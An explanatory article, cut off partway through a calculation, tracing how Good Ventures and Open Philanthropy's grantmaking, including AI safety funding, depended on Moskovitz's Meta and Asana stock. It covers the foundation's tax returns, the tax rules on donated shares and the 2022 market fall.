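# How Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy depended on Meta and Asana stock

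## The donors, the foundation and the grantmaker

Good Ventures is the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and the software company Asana. Good Ventures is the largest funder of work to make artificial intelligence safe, and it also pays for global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. Most of the money came from Moskovitz's Facebook shares.

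When the stock market fell in 2022, the assets available for the couple's giving lost almost half their value, Alexander Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Berger helped to run Open Philanthropy, the organisation that recommends most of Good Ventures' grants. Open Philanthropy responded by raising its standard for global health grants, and a group of charities got $350 million instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned for them. Within months it also raised its standard for AI safety grants. Total grants still grew in 2022, from roughly $400 million to over $650 million, so the loss reduced the growth that Open Philanthropy had planned.

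### Who owns, who recommends, who signs

Moskovitz joined Facebook full-time in 2004 and later led Asana as chief executive until 2025, according to his Open Philanthropy board biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. He and Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011 and began a joint research project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007. The partners named that project Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, citing its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving 2025).

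Tuna has described the partnership as a substitute for building a foundation staff. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said that when the couple started, there was little infrastructure for donors with a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. The partners were barely separate in the early years. According to GiveWell's 2015 board document *Attachment C Open Phil roles and responsibilities*, GiveWell employed all of Open Philanthropy's staff, while Good Ventures covered half of its operating costs and provided the office.

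Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in 2017 but stayed close to its donors. Tuna chairs its four-member board of managers. The other members are Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger, so the couple hold half the seats. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from 2025, describes Tuna and Moskovitz as the source of most of its grantmaking money and of its operating budget. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's research.

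The grantmaker's staff find a possible recipient, investigate it and recommend an amount. A legal entity, most often the Good Ventures Foundation, then awards the money. The foundation's board consists of Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The grantmaker's staff make much of the decision. In the grantmaker's AI and biosecurity work, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by Coefficient Giving.

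Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, and gives some conservative groups working on AI policy as an example of a possible poor fit. A grantee could therefore lose funding because of the donors' preferences as well as a fall in the value of their shares. A footnote in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) is therefore important, because it attributes the fall in assets to the market alone and adds that the main donors still planned to give away virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes.

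### Where the money sits

That plan goes further than the Giving Pledge, the couple's 2010 promise to give away at least half of their wealth. Neither is legally binding. Moskovitz can keep, sell or otherwise use the shares he holds in his own name until he donates them. Once he donates them to a foundation, the foundation can use them only for charitable purposes.

Five kinds of entity besides the couple can hold the money before it reaches a grantee, going by Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* and Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

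| Where the money can sit | What it is | Public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The couple's own names and trusts | Private property, including shares they mean to give later | None, though securities filings show some large or insider stakes |
| Good Ventures Foundation | A private foundation, created in 2012 | A yearly Form 990-PF |
| Good Ventures LLC | A for-profit investment firm, created in 2012, which donates its net earnings to the foundation | None |
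| Donor-advised funds | Accounts at a public charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation; the charity owns the money and the donor advises on its use | None for a single account; the host charity files one return for all of them |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund (formerly Open Philanthropy Action Fund) | A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, with more freedom to lobby than a charity | A yearly Form 990 |
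| Coefficient Giving Advisors (formerly Open Philanthropy Advisors) | A public charity that houses funds pooled from several donors | A yearly Form 990 |

An earlier Good Ventures charity, created by the couple in 2011 under the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, closed at the end of 2018. The grantmaker's staff mostly work for two other organizations that make no grants: a nonprofit for research and a limited liability company for nearly everything else. Open Philanthropy explained in 2017 that contributions to its operating costs would have been tax-deductible if it were a private foundation. It still preferred a company because its staff could then spend time on opportunities outside ordinary charity, such as investing in the plant-based meat maker Impossible Foods or supporting housing advocates.

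That flexibility leaves outsiders with less information. Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?* says donors who run a foundation alongside their company make at least one segment of their giving transparent and commit it to philanthropy. Good Ventures fits that description. Siviq, a website that indexes nonprofit tax returns, lists 2024 returns for the foundation, the Action Fund, the public charity and the research nonprofit. It lists no returns for the investment firm or the couple's personal holdings.

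The most useful of these documents is the foundation's Form 990-PF, the public tax return that US private foundations file each year. It lists the foundation's assets, the gifts it received, what it sold and the grants it paid. The foundation's fiscal year is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2022 ran from July 2021 to June 2022. The 2022 market fall is therefore split across two returns.

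When the couple donate shares, the foundation takes over their cost basis, the original cost from which the tax authorities measure a gain. If a founder's share cost one cent and the foundation sells it for $300, the taxable gain is $299.99. Very large gains on the foundation's tax return are therefore a sign, though not proof, that it sold founder's stock.

### From share prices to grants

Open Philanthropy's "available assets", which fell by almost half in 2022, are everything the donors intend to give away, wherever it is held. They include any Meta shares that Moskovitz holds in his own name but intends to donate. The couple have never published the total, so outsiders cannot check the reported fall directly. The foundation's tax returns cover one part of the total, and estimates of Moskovitz's personal wealth cover a different but overlapping part.

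The damage from a market fall depends on how concentrated the fortune is, meaning how much of it is in one company's stock. If 80% of a fund is in one share and that share halves, the fund loses 40% even if the rest holds steady. Investors call a fall from a peak to a later low a drawdown. Undoing one takes a larger percentage gain than the loss. A fund that drops from $100 million to $60 million has had a 40% drawdown and must gain 67% to recover.

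A fall in assets affects grantees by raising the funding bar, the lowest expected good per dollar at which the grantmaker will still make a grant. Suppose a funder has $150 million and can choose among three $50 million grants, which would do 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 units of good per dollar. It funds all three, so its bar is 1,000. If it loses a third of its money, it must drop the weakest grant and its bar rises to 1,500, although the charity that loses out is as good as before. Berger and Favaloro describe the ideal method as ranking every possible grant over the next 50 years, with the last one the funder can afford setting the bar. Nobody could draw up such a list, so Open Philanthropy used a rough model instead.

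In 2022 Open Philanthropy divided its giving into two portfolios. Global health and wellbeing covered farm animal welfare, scientific research and the charities that GiveWell recommends. The longtermist portfolio, later renamed global catastrophic risks, covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. By Berger's figures, roughly 70% of the funding through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to the longtermist portfolio. Different teams chose the grants, but both portfolios drew on the same pool of assets.

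The lifetime pledge commits the couple to a spend-down, which means giving away all the capital by some date instead of spending only the returns indefinitely. A foundation that earns 7% a year can spend 5% indefinitely, but it will run out of money if it spends 12%. Tuna said in the Stanford PACS interview that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate. A funder spending at that rate has less time to wait for a fallen share price to recover and less reason to hold on to its money.

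There are two different annual totals for grants, recommended and paid. Recommended grants are those the grantmaker approves in a calendar year, across all its donors. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, puts that total at over $400 million for 2021. Paid grants are what one foundation disburses in its own fiscal year. A three-year grant of $30 million that the grantmaker approves in November 2022 adds $30 million to that year's recommended total. If the Good Ventures Foundation pays it in yearly instalments, it adds about $10 million to each of three tax returns. If a donor-advised fund pays it, it never appears on the foundation's return. One total can therefore rise in a year when the other falls.

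### How much of AI safety funding comes from this source

Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. The best current source for a number is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders that the online funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. It lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving for 2025, or 72% of that year's total of about $566 million. The next largest entries are Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, at $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed, at $35 million.

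That percentage is a rough estimate. Manifund calculated the $409 million from the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, and one of them, with $85 million of grants, also supports work on catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, the share drops to 67%. Some entries overlap, since one funder on the list may give to another, and smaller donors are missing. The public lists also omit some of Coefficient Giving's own grants, which makes its calculated share lower.

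Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion of giving across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore supplied about four-fifths of the total. The letter does not give a separate breakdown for AI safety grants, but if they had the same mix, Good Ventures would have supplied about 58% of the field's funding in 2025.

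A rougher calculation gives a lower share. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, or 22% to 37% of that total. The gap is probably due in part to definitions, since the $168 million may leave out policy grants and the climate comparison may count funders that Manifund does not. A multiple of "about 20" is too imprecise to replace a funder-by-funder count, but the lower result is a good reason not to present 72% as a measurement. A range from a little over half to seven-tenths is more defensible for 2025.

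Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to provide $1 billion of the about $1.85 billion on its list for 2026, or 54%. That share is falling because other funders' giving is growing faster. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, goes from nothing to $250 million on the list. The other funders' total also includes money from Moskovitz, who is providing $29 million of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The list counts those grants under the fund's name.

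## How Facebook shares became a grantmaking budget, 2004 to 2020

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook at Harvard in February 2004 and left in 2008 to start Asana, but kept a large block of Facebook shares. In October 2010 Forbes estimated his fortune at $1.4 billion and attributed all of it to a 6% stake in Facebook, according to CTV News' *Who are America's youngest billionaires* and The Harvard Crimson's *Zuckerberg Not the Youngest Billionaire* (2010). The estimate included nothing for Asana, which was then a young startup.

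Dustin Moskovitz's fortune on the Forbes billionaires list of March 2011 implies that he owned about 5.4% of Facebook, not the 2.34% that accounts of the list often give. Digital Trends' *Facebook lands six on Forbes billionaires list* (2011) gives his fortune as $2.7 billion, when investors valued Facebook at $50 billion. A 2.34% share would have been worth only $1.17 billion.

A year later, Facebook reported a still higher figure in its April 2012 listing document, which said Moskovitz held 133,698,645 shares on 31 March 2012, or 7.0% of all existing shares. Forbes may have given a lower percentage because it allowed for options and stock awards that employees had not yet turned into shares. At the listing price of $38, Moskovitz's holding was worth $5.1 billion.

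Reports differ on whether he sold any Facebook stock when the company went public in May 2012. Primack's *Facebook IPO* (2012) put his proceeds at $285 million, from 7.5 million shares, assuming the banks running the sale would use their full option to buy extra shares. AP's *Facebook co-founder sells 450,000 shares* (2012) reports that he sold nothing in the listing, so the banks evidently did not buy those shares. That August he sold 450,000 shares for $18.79 to $20.08 each, about half the listing price. AP added that he could sell 7 million more that he had already converted into tradable stock, roughly what would remain of the 7.5 million.

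### Where the public record ends

Facebook has two classes of stock. Class A shares trade publicly and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their owner can convert them one-for-one into Class A shares at any time. The table shows Moskovitz's reported holding in millions of shares, including shares in several family and personal trusts.

| Date | Class A | Class B | Total | Share of the company |
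|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2012 | 0 | 133.7 | 133.7 | 7.0% |
| 31 March 2013 | 60.7 | 63.9 | 124.6 | 5.2% |
| February 2014 | not separated here | not separated here | 95.4 | 3.7% |
| 31 March 2015 | undisclosed | 48.9 | unknown | unknown |
| 31 March 2020 | undisclosed | 32.6 | unknown | unknown |
| 31 March 2022 | undisclosed | 16.3 | unknown | unknown |
| 1 April 2024 | undisclosed | under 0.9 | unknown | unknown |

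Most of the early decline in Moskovitz's Facebook holding came before the end of 2012 or during 2013. Moskovitz (2013) reported 124.6 million shares at the end of December 2012 in *Schedule 13G*, a form that large shareholders file with the US securities regulator. Facebook's annual proxy statement, sent to shareholders before they vote, gave almost the same total for March 2013 and listed the holding by trust (Facebook, 2013). The next filing put the total at 95.4 million, according to Adweek's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Controls 4.71% Of Outstanding Shares*.

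Adweek's percentage overstates Moskovitz's share of the whole company, because the regulator's form divides a holder's stock by the Class A shares plus that holder's own Class B shares, leaving out everyone else's Class B shares. Facebook had about 2.55 billion shares across both classes in January 2014, according to a copy of its annual report on Docoh (2014), a website that tracks company filings. Moskovitz therefore held about 3.7% of the company.

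Moskovitz's reported holding fell by 29 million shares between the end of 2012 and February 2014, but those shares cannot all have gone to the Good Ventures Foundation. They were worth about $780 million at the 31 December 2012 closing price of $26.62, and the foundation received $253 million in gifts from all sources in the two fiscal years to June 2014. He must have sold many of the shares or given them to other recipients, such as the donor-advised funds that also hold money for the couple's giving, but no public document gives the breakdown.

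The February 2014 filing is the last full count of Moskovitz's Facebook shares. Federal rules require the form only from holders of more than 5% of a listed class, and his stake had fallen to 4.71%. Facebook still asked him for his Class A number when it prepared its next proxy statements. In 2015, it wrote that he "did not respond to our request for ownership information" and printed "N/A" in the table. Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020) repeats the explanation.

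After 2014, outsiders can follow only the Class B shares, and a fall in that number is hard to interpret. Moskovitz may have sold the missing shares, given them away, or converted them to Class A stock and kept them. Meta's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022) lists 16,297,639 Class B shares for him in March 2022, almost exactly half the 32,595,276 he held in March 2020. This looks like a planned transfer or conversion, though Meta gave no reason for it.

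Meta's *2024 Proxy Statement* does not list Moskovitz in its ownership table. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then held all but about 877,000 of the Class B shares, so Moskovitz could have held at most that many. He could still have owned tens of millions of Class A shares, because the table lists outside holders only if they own more than 5% of a class.

Some of the shares may have been meant for other people, so even a complete count could overstate what was available for giving. Of the 32.6 million Class B shares in 2020, 6.8 million belonged to a "Remainder Interest Trust" dated March 2018. An annuity trust that Moskovitz had set up exactly ten years before that date held the same number in 2015. Wealthy families commonly use annuity trusts to pass a stock's future growth to heirs with little gift tax. Facebook did not name the beneficiaries of Moskovitz's annuity trust.

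Moskovitz's remaining shares were still a very large holding in a single company. At the 31 March 2020 closing price of about $167 a share, his Class B stock alone was worth $5.4 billion, more than his whole stake had been worth at the listing price eight years before. He had no obvious need to keep the shares for influence over the company, since he had left in 2008 and, under a voting agreement, Zuckerberg voted Moskovitz's Class B shares on most matters.

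### Give first, then sell

A charity cannot pay staff or buy malaria nets with shares, so somebody has to sell the shares first. In the United States, it matters a great deal whether the founder or the foundation sells them.

If a founder sells $100 million of listed stock that cost him almost nothing and donates the proceeds, nearly the whole $100 million is taxable gain. The top federal rate on such gains has been 23.8% since 2013, including a surcharge on investment income, so he would have $76.2 million left to donate. California, where Moskovitz and Tuna made their careers, also taxes gains at up to 13.3%, which would reduce that to about $63 million. He could recover part of the tax by deducting his cash gift from his income.

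The other route runs as follows:

1. The founder transfers the shares to the foundation. He owes no tax on the gain, because he has not sold anything.
2. The foundation records a gift of $100 million, the market value on the day. For tax purposes it inherits the founder's cost of almost nothing.
3. The foundation sells the shares. It pays a small federal excise tax on the gain, which was 2% for most of this period and 1% in years when a foundation raised its payout enough. Congress replaced both rates with a single rate of 1.39% for tax years starting after 20 December 2019.
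4. It invests the remaining $98 million or so in other assets.
5. It makes grants from the returns, from the capital or from both.

The founder would have to sell about $129 million of stock to put $98 million in cash into the foundation, counting only federal tax and before any deduction. Giving shares is cheaper than giving cash because the government collects less tax, which leaves more of the stock's value for charity.

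Donors who give listed stock to a private foundation also get an income tax deduction for its full market value, even though they never paid tax on its growth. But they can use such deductions against only 20% of their income each year, and can carry unused amounts forward for five more years. The Good Ventures Foundation received $1.02 billion in fiscal 2020. If all of that was stock from the couple, they would have needed an income of about $850 million a year for six years to use the whole deduction, and more if they made other gifts. For donors who give away most of a fortune, avoiding capital gains tax is therefore probably worth more than the deduction.

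Under these rules, a founder also benefits from waiting to donate, provided the stock rises. He pays no tax on the gain while he holds his shares, so all of it stays invested, and he pays no capital gains tax when he donates them, however large the gain. The 450,000 shares that Moskovitz sold in August 2012 brought in nearly $9 million before tax. In March 2020 they would have been worth about $75 million, and he could have given them all to the foundation without paying capital gains tax.

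The Giving Pledge did not set a yearly timetable either. Loomis (2011) wrote in *Charity on a grand scale* that signers may give "during their life or at death".

A founder who sells his own shares to diversify loses roughly a quarter to a third of the proceeds to tax, while a foundation doing the same loses 1% or 2%. A donor who is certain to give the money away can therefore diversify cheaply by donating the shares early and letting the foundation sell them. But he then can't take the money back or spend it on, say, election campaigns.

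### Seven dollars in for each dollar out

The foundation's tax returns show how much more it received in gifts than it gave in grants. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of those returns by the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Disbursements consist mainly of grants but can include the cost of making them.

| Fiscal year ending June | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Net assets at year end |
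|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28.6 | 0 | 27.0 |
| 2014 | 224.9 | 2.4 | 261.0 |
| 2015 | 226.1 | 7.6 | 491.0 |
| 2016 | 252.8 | 18.0 | 733.5 |
| 2017 | 279.2 | 76.6 | 985.3 |
| 2018 | 403.3 | 39.3 | 1,461.5 |
| 2019 | 552.2 | 106.3 | 2,057.7 |
| 2020 | 1,017.2 | 151.3 | 3,272.3 |
| Total | 2,984.3 | 401.6 | |

Over the eight years, the foundation took in $2.98 billion, more than seven times the $0.40 billion it disbursed. Its net assets grew from $27 million in June 2013 to $3.27 billion in June 2020. Nearly four-fifths of that growth came from gifts in excess of disbursements, and most of the rest came from investment returns.

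A third of all the money, $1.02 billion, arrived in fiscal 2020. If it came as Facebook shares at around $200 each, a typical price that year, the gift took about 5 million shares, less than 4% of the 2012 holding. At the August 2012 price, it would have taken more than 50 million. The foundation's largest gift, $1.9 billion, came in fiscal 2023.

These totals understate what Good Ventures gave away, because the couple also made grants through other entities, but they are a fair measure of how fast money built up in the foundation. The couple could move shares into it much faster than Open Philanthropy could recommend grants. Open Philanthropy was still a young project for most of the period, and it had to find and investigate grants before recommending them.

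Federal law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of the average value of its investments each year, and gives it until the end of the following year to do so. The foundation's tax returns suggest that this rule set the pace of its giving at first. If the average is estimated as the midpoint between opening and closing net assets, the foundation owed about $7.2 million for fiscal 2014 and disbursed $7.6 million in fiscal 2015. It owed about $18.8 million for fiscal 2015 and disbursed $18.0 million the next year. In fiscal 2017 it disbursed more than twice what the rule required, and in 2019 and 2020 about 1.7 times, so the legal minimum no longer explained the size of its giving. The rule also did little to hold down the foundation's assets, because the gifts it received each year were several times the required payout.

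Another federal rule usually limits the combined holdings of a foundation, its donors and their families to 20% of a business's voting stock. Moskovitz's shares carried 7.5% of the votes at Facebook in 2012 and 8.3% in 2013, so the rule never forced the foundation to sell its Facebook stock. His own stake in Asana was far above 20%, and in that situation a foundation may keep no more than 2% of the company for long. This made Facebook stock the natural choice for the couple's donations.

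ProPublica's summary does not name the securities that the foundation received, sold or kept. It lists only $156 million in gains on sales over the eight years, but that figure does not show how much donated stock the foundation sold, because a foundation's books measure a gain from the stock's value on the day of the gift. If the foundation sells donated stock immediately, the book gain is close to zero, even though the gain for excise tax is almost the entire sale price. The foundation could therefore have reported a small gain whether it sold all the stock at once or sold none of it.

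The foundation's dividends are better evidence of what it held. Facebook paid none until 2024, but in every year from fiscal 2014 to fiscal 2020 the foundation reported dividends worth between 1.5% and 1.7% of its average net assets (a figure that can also include bond interest). Broad funds of American shares paid about 2% in those years. The foundation must have held a great deal besides Facebook stock, and the steady percentage suggests that it converted new gifts into other investments fairly soon. If so, the couple would have held most of their Facebook stock in their own names and trusts, where selling was costly, and much less of it through the foundation.

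### The first grants for AI safety

Open Philanthropy first recommended a grant for AI safety in August 2015, when it recommended $1.2 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The money expanded a round of research grants that Elon Musk had funded with $10 million. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

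The amounts then grew quickly, though unevenly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In 2020 it recommended $7.7 million over two years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on AI safety long before large funders took an interest.

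These five grants total about $99 million, of which $85 million went to OpenAI and the Georgetown centre. The other three come to $14 million over five years. The total for AI safety funding by 2020 therefore depends heavily on whether one counts a general AI laboratory and a centre for technology policy.

If paid in equal annual instalments, the Georgetown and Machine Intelligence Research Institute grants would have cost about $15 million in 2020, a tenth of what the Good Ventures Foundation disbursed in fiscal 2020. That sum excludes smaller AI grants, and another of the couple's entities may have paid part of it.

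## Asana's listing, the 2021 peak and the 2022 fall

Moskovitz's other large holding was in Asana, whose software helps teams assign and track their work. On 31 July 2020, two months before the stock began trading in New York, he owned 36% of the company. His 54.5 million shares carried 39% of the votes, according to Asana's filing with the securities regulator, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020).

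Asana chose a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell their stock on the exchange and the company issues no new shares. The listing therefore raised no money for Asana, which had lost $118.6 million on revenue of $142.6 million in the year to January 2020. Moskovitz's personal trust had already lent the company $450 million in the first half of 2020, enough to cover almost four years of losses at that rate.

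The loan exposed Moskovitz further to Asana's share price. Interest of 3.5% a year was added to the debt, which would reach $534 million after five years. Asana would then repay him in stock, unless it had gone bankrupt or something similar had happened. If the share price was between about $20 and $31, he would receive shares worth the amount owed. Above that range, he would get 17.0 million shares and keep the extra gain. Below it, he would get 27.2 million shares and bear the extra loss. Asana also disclosed that he had personally guaranteed the rent on its San Francisco office for more than 12 years. If the company had failed, he could have lost money on his shares, the loan and the lease at once.

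Asana's shares opened at $27 on 30 September 2020 and closed at $28.80, which valued the company at $5.5 billion (Fortune, 2020). Moskovitz's shares were worth about $1.6 billion at that price, not counting the loan. The $21 that some accounts give as the opening price was only a "reference price" for the listing, according to Inside Arbitrage, a website that tracks share purchases by company insiders.

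The loan terms allowed Asana to convert the debt into stock early if the share price stayed high enough, and Asana did so on 1 July 2021. Moskovitz received more than 17 million shares at just above $31 each, when they were trading at $63, according to Financial Advisor's *Facebook Co-Founder Moskovitz Builds A Second Fortune With Asana*, a Bloomberg article from autumn 2021. In less than 18 months, his $450 million loan had become stock worth over $1 billion. At the end of 2022, the same number of shares was worth about $234 million.

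### A billion dollars of share purchases

In June 2021 Moskovitz also began buying Asana stock on the open market. He paid $39 to $46 a share in the first half of that month, according to Benzinga's *Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz Buying Up Shares In June*. He kept buying as the price more than doubled, sometimes paying close to $100, according to Inside Arbitrage's *Dustin Moskovitz Purchases Asana Through an Established Trading Plan* (2023). By the end of September 2021 he had 76.6 million shares. Bloomberg at the time valued his Asana stake at almost $8 billion and his total fortune at $26 billion.

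Moskovitz kept buying Asana stock as it fell. Between 30 December 2021 and 4 February 2022 he bought another 7 million shares for about $400 million, an average of $57 each. That brought his purchases since June 2021 to $1.02 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Asana CEO Buys $1 Billion Of Company Stock*. Ben Silverman of InsiderScore, a firm that tracks insider trading reports, said this appeared to be the first time one insider had bought $1 billion of stock outside a buyout. Moskovitz now had 84.3 million shares, close to half the company.

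InvestorPlace reported that he made these purchases under a 10b5-1 plan, a schedule that an insider sets in advance to avoid trading on private information. The dates are therefore weaker evidence of his opinion on any given day than they seem. The plan was still running on 25 February 2022, when he bought 250,000 shares at $51 to $56.

In September 2022 Moskovitz bought 19.27 million new shares directly from Asana for about $350 million, or $18.16 each, according to InvestorPlace's *Why This Facebook Founder Is Doubling Down on a Hypergrowth Tech Stock*. By then the stock had lost more than 60% of its value since January. The money went to the company, as his 2020 loan had, whereas his open-market purchases had paid other shareholders. Between January 2020 and September 2022 he put at least $1.8 billion into Asana, counting the loan and both kinds of purchase.

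No public document shows where he got the cash. Asana paid no dividends, so he must have sold other assets, used savings or borrowed. He may have sold Meta stock, since his Class B holding halved between March 2020 and March 2022, but he could also have converted those shares and kept them.

Moskovitz said he bought Asana stock as a way to invest for his philanthropy. That fits the couple's plan to give away virtually all of their wealth, because grantees would eventually receive any gain and bear any loss. Voting control is a weaker explanation, since he already had over 60% of the votes before some of the purchases.

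Still, Moskovitz could not turn Asana stock into grants as easily as Meta stock. Asana's rules let owners of its ten-vote Class B shares move them to a charitable foundation without losing the extra votes, as long as the owner still shared control of the shares. But the Good Ventures Foundation could not keep more than 2% of the company for long, so Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had to hold most of the stake themselves until they were ready to sell it or have the foundation sell it.

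By the end of 2022, Moskovitz's $1.02 billion of open-market purchases had lost at least $660 million on paper. The shares he bought for about $39 in June 2021 had lost 65% of their value, and he had paid a higher price for nearly all the others. Asana announced in March 2023 that he planned to buy up to 30 million more shares, and by July he was buying again under a new trading plan. He owned about 53% of the company when he stepped down as chief executive in 2025.

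### How far the two stocks fell

The table compares both companies with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It uses closing prices, except for Asana's peak, which is the highest price reached during a trading day.

| | Peak | End of 2021 | 2022 low | End of 2022 | Peak to low | Calendar 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $382 (September 2021) | $336.35 | $88.91 (3 November) | $120.34 | −77% | −64% |
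| Asana | $145 (November 2021) | $74.55 | about $13 (December) | $13.77 | −91% | −82% |
| S&P 500 | 4,797 (January 2022) | 4,766 | 3,577 (12 October) | 3,840 | −25% | −19% |

Rising interest rates hurt all three. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4% by December. Higher rates make future profits worth less today. At an interest rate of 2%, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth $82 now, but at 5% it is worth only $61. Companies whose profits lie far in the future lose the most value, and Asana had no profits yet.

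Most of Meta's fall came from its own problems, and much of it happened on two days. On 3 February 2022 the stock fell 26%, erasing more than $230 billion of market value. Meta had just reported the first decline in Facebook's daily users and said it expected Apple's new iPhone privacy rules to cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue that year. If Moskovitz then held the 16.3 million Class B shares that Meta listed for him in March, he lost about $1.4 billion on them that day.

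Meta's stock fell another 25% on 27 October. The company's quarterly profit had dropped by half, yet Zuckerberg planned to spend more in 2023, partly on the virtual reality projects he called the metaverse. The stock reached its low for the year a week later.

Asana's investors worried about losses more than sales. In December 2021 the company reported that quarterly revenue had grown 70% and beaten forecasts, but it lost 37 cents a share when analysts had expected a loss of 27 cents. MarketWatch (2021) reported that the stock initially fell 14% in after-hours trading. In March 2022 Asana forecast more revenue for the next quarter than Wall Street expected, but also a larger loss, of 35 to 36 cents a share instead of 27. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported an after-hours fall of more than 20%. Moskovitz pointed to faster revenue growth and strong demand from large customers.

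About half of Asana's fall in price came before 2022 began, so figures for calendar 2022 exclude it. The stock dropped from $145 in mid-November 2021 to less than $75 at the end of December, which cut the value of Moskovitz's stake by more than $5 billion.

### The foundation lost much less than the donors

Berger said that available assets had lost "almost half their value over the course of 2022". Because he was measuring from January, the fall from the donors' peak in autumn 2021 was probably larger. He also said that the supply of good projects had previously limited longtermist grants more than money had, but that the two portfolios now competed more directly for the same funds.

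The Good Ventures Foundation's tax return shows a much milder fall, with net assets down 10%, from $4.28 billion to $3.85 billion, in the year to June 2022. The figures below are in millions of dollars. They come from ProPublica's summary, except for the remaining change, which is the amount needed to make them add up.

| Year to June 2022 | |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start | 4,279 |
| Gifts received | +170 |
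| Investment income and gains on sales | +457 |
| Grants and other expenses | −406 |
| Remaining change | −654 |
| Net assets at the end | 3,846 |

Revenue exceeded expenses by $221 million, which alone would have increased the foundation's assets. The missing $654 million is most likely a fall in the value of investments it still held, because revenue on this form includes gains on sales but not changes in the price of unsold assets. The previous year supports this reading, since net assets grew by $784 million more than the surplus in fiscal 2021, when markets rose steeply.

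However, $654 million overstates the foundation's investment losses. When the foundation sells an investment that has risen in value, the gain moves into revenue and out of the value of its remaining holdings. Subtracting the $654 million from the $457 million of income and gains gives the fairest measure, a net loss of about $198 million, which is less than 5% of what the foundation had at the start of the year.

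The other $235 million of the fall in net assets came from spending. The foundation received $170 million in gifts, its smallest total since fiscal 2013, and for the first time it paid out more than it received. Between June 2021 and February 2022, Moskovitz had spent about six times the value of those gifts on Asana shares.

The dates explain part of the contrast with "almost half", but they cannot explain most of it. The foundation's fiscal year began in July 2021, when stock prices were still well below their peak, and ended before Meta's October fall. Even so, over that year Meta fell 54% and the S&P 500 lost about 11%, including dividends. If the foundation's other investments had broken even, an investment loss of 5% would imply that only about 9% of its assets were in Meta stock. It may have held more at first and sold it before the fall. Private funds could also have made the loss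 look smaller, because their managers often mark down prices months after the stock market falls.

Moskovitz's own shares lost far more value than the foundation's net assets did. He had roughly 77 million Asana shares at the start of 2022, before that winter's last purchases, and they lost about $4.7 billion over the calendar year. His 16.3 million Class B shares in Meta lost about $3.5 billion, if he held that many throughout. The two losses total about $8.2 billion, about 19 times the fall in the foundation's net assets. Most of the loss in available assets was therefore almost certainly in wealth that the donors had not yet given to the foundation. Some of it may also have been in Good Ventures LLC and the couple's donor-advised funds.

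Open Philanthropy paused most new AI safety grants in November 2022. Karnofsky, then Berger's co-chief executive, confirmed at the time that available capital had fallen, partly because of Meta's stock. But he warned that published estimates of the couple's net worth substantially understated the available resources, partly because they omitted money already in foundations. The tax return supports his point, since the Good Ventures Foundation alone still had $3.85 billion that June. Because the estimates omitted this money, a percentage fall in Moskovitz's published net worth would overstate the fall in money for grants.

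Karnofsky also cautioned that Meta stock was a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people seemed to assume, though he did not give a percentage.

### How much could have been in Meta?

The reported loss allows a rough estimate of that percentage. What follows is arithmetic on assumptions, not a record of what the couple owned.

Take "almost half" to mean 48%. Suppose that at the start of 2022 a share *w* of available assets was in Meta, which fell 64.2% that year, and that everything else matched the S&P 500, which lost 18.1% including dividends. Then:

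64.2 × *w* + 18.1 × (1 − *w*) = 48
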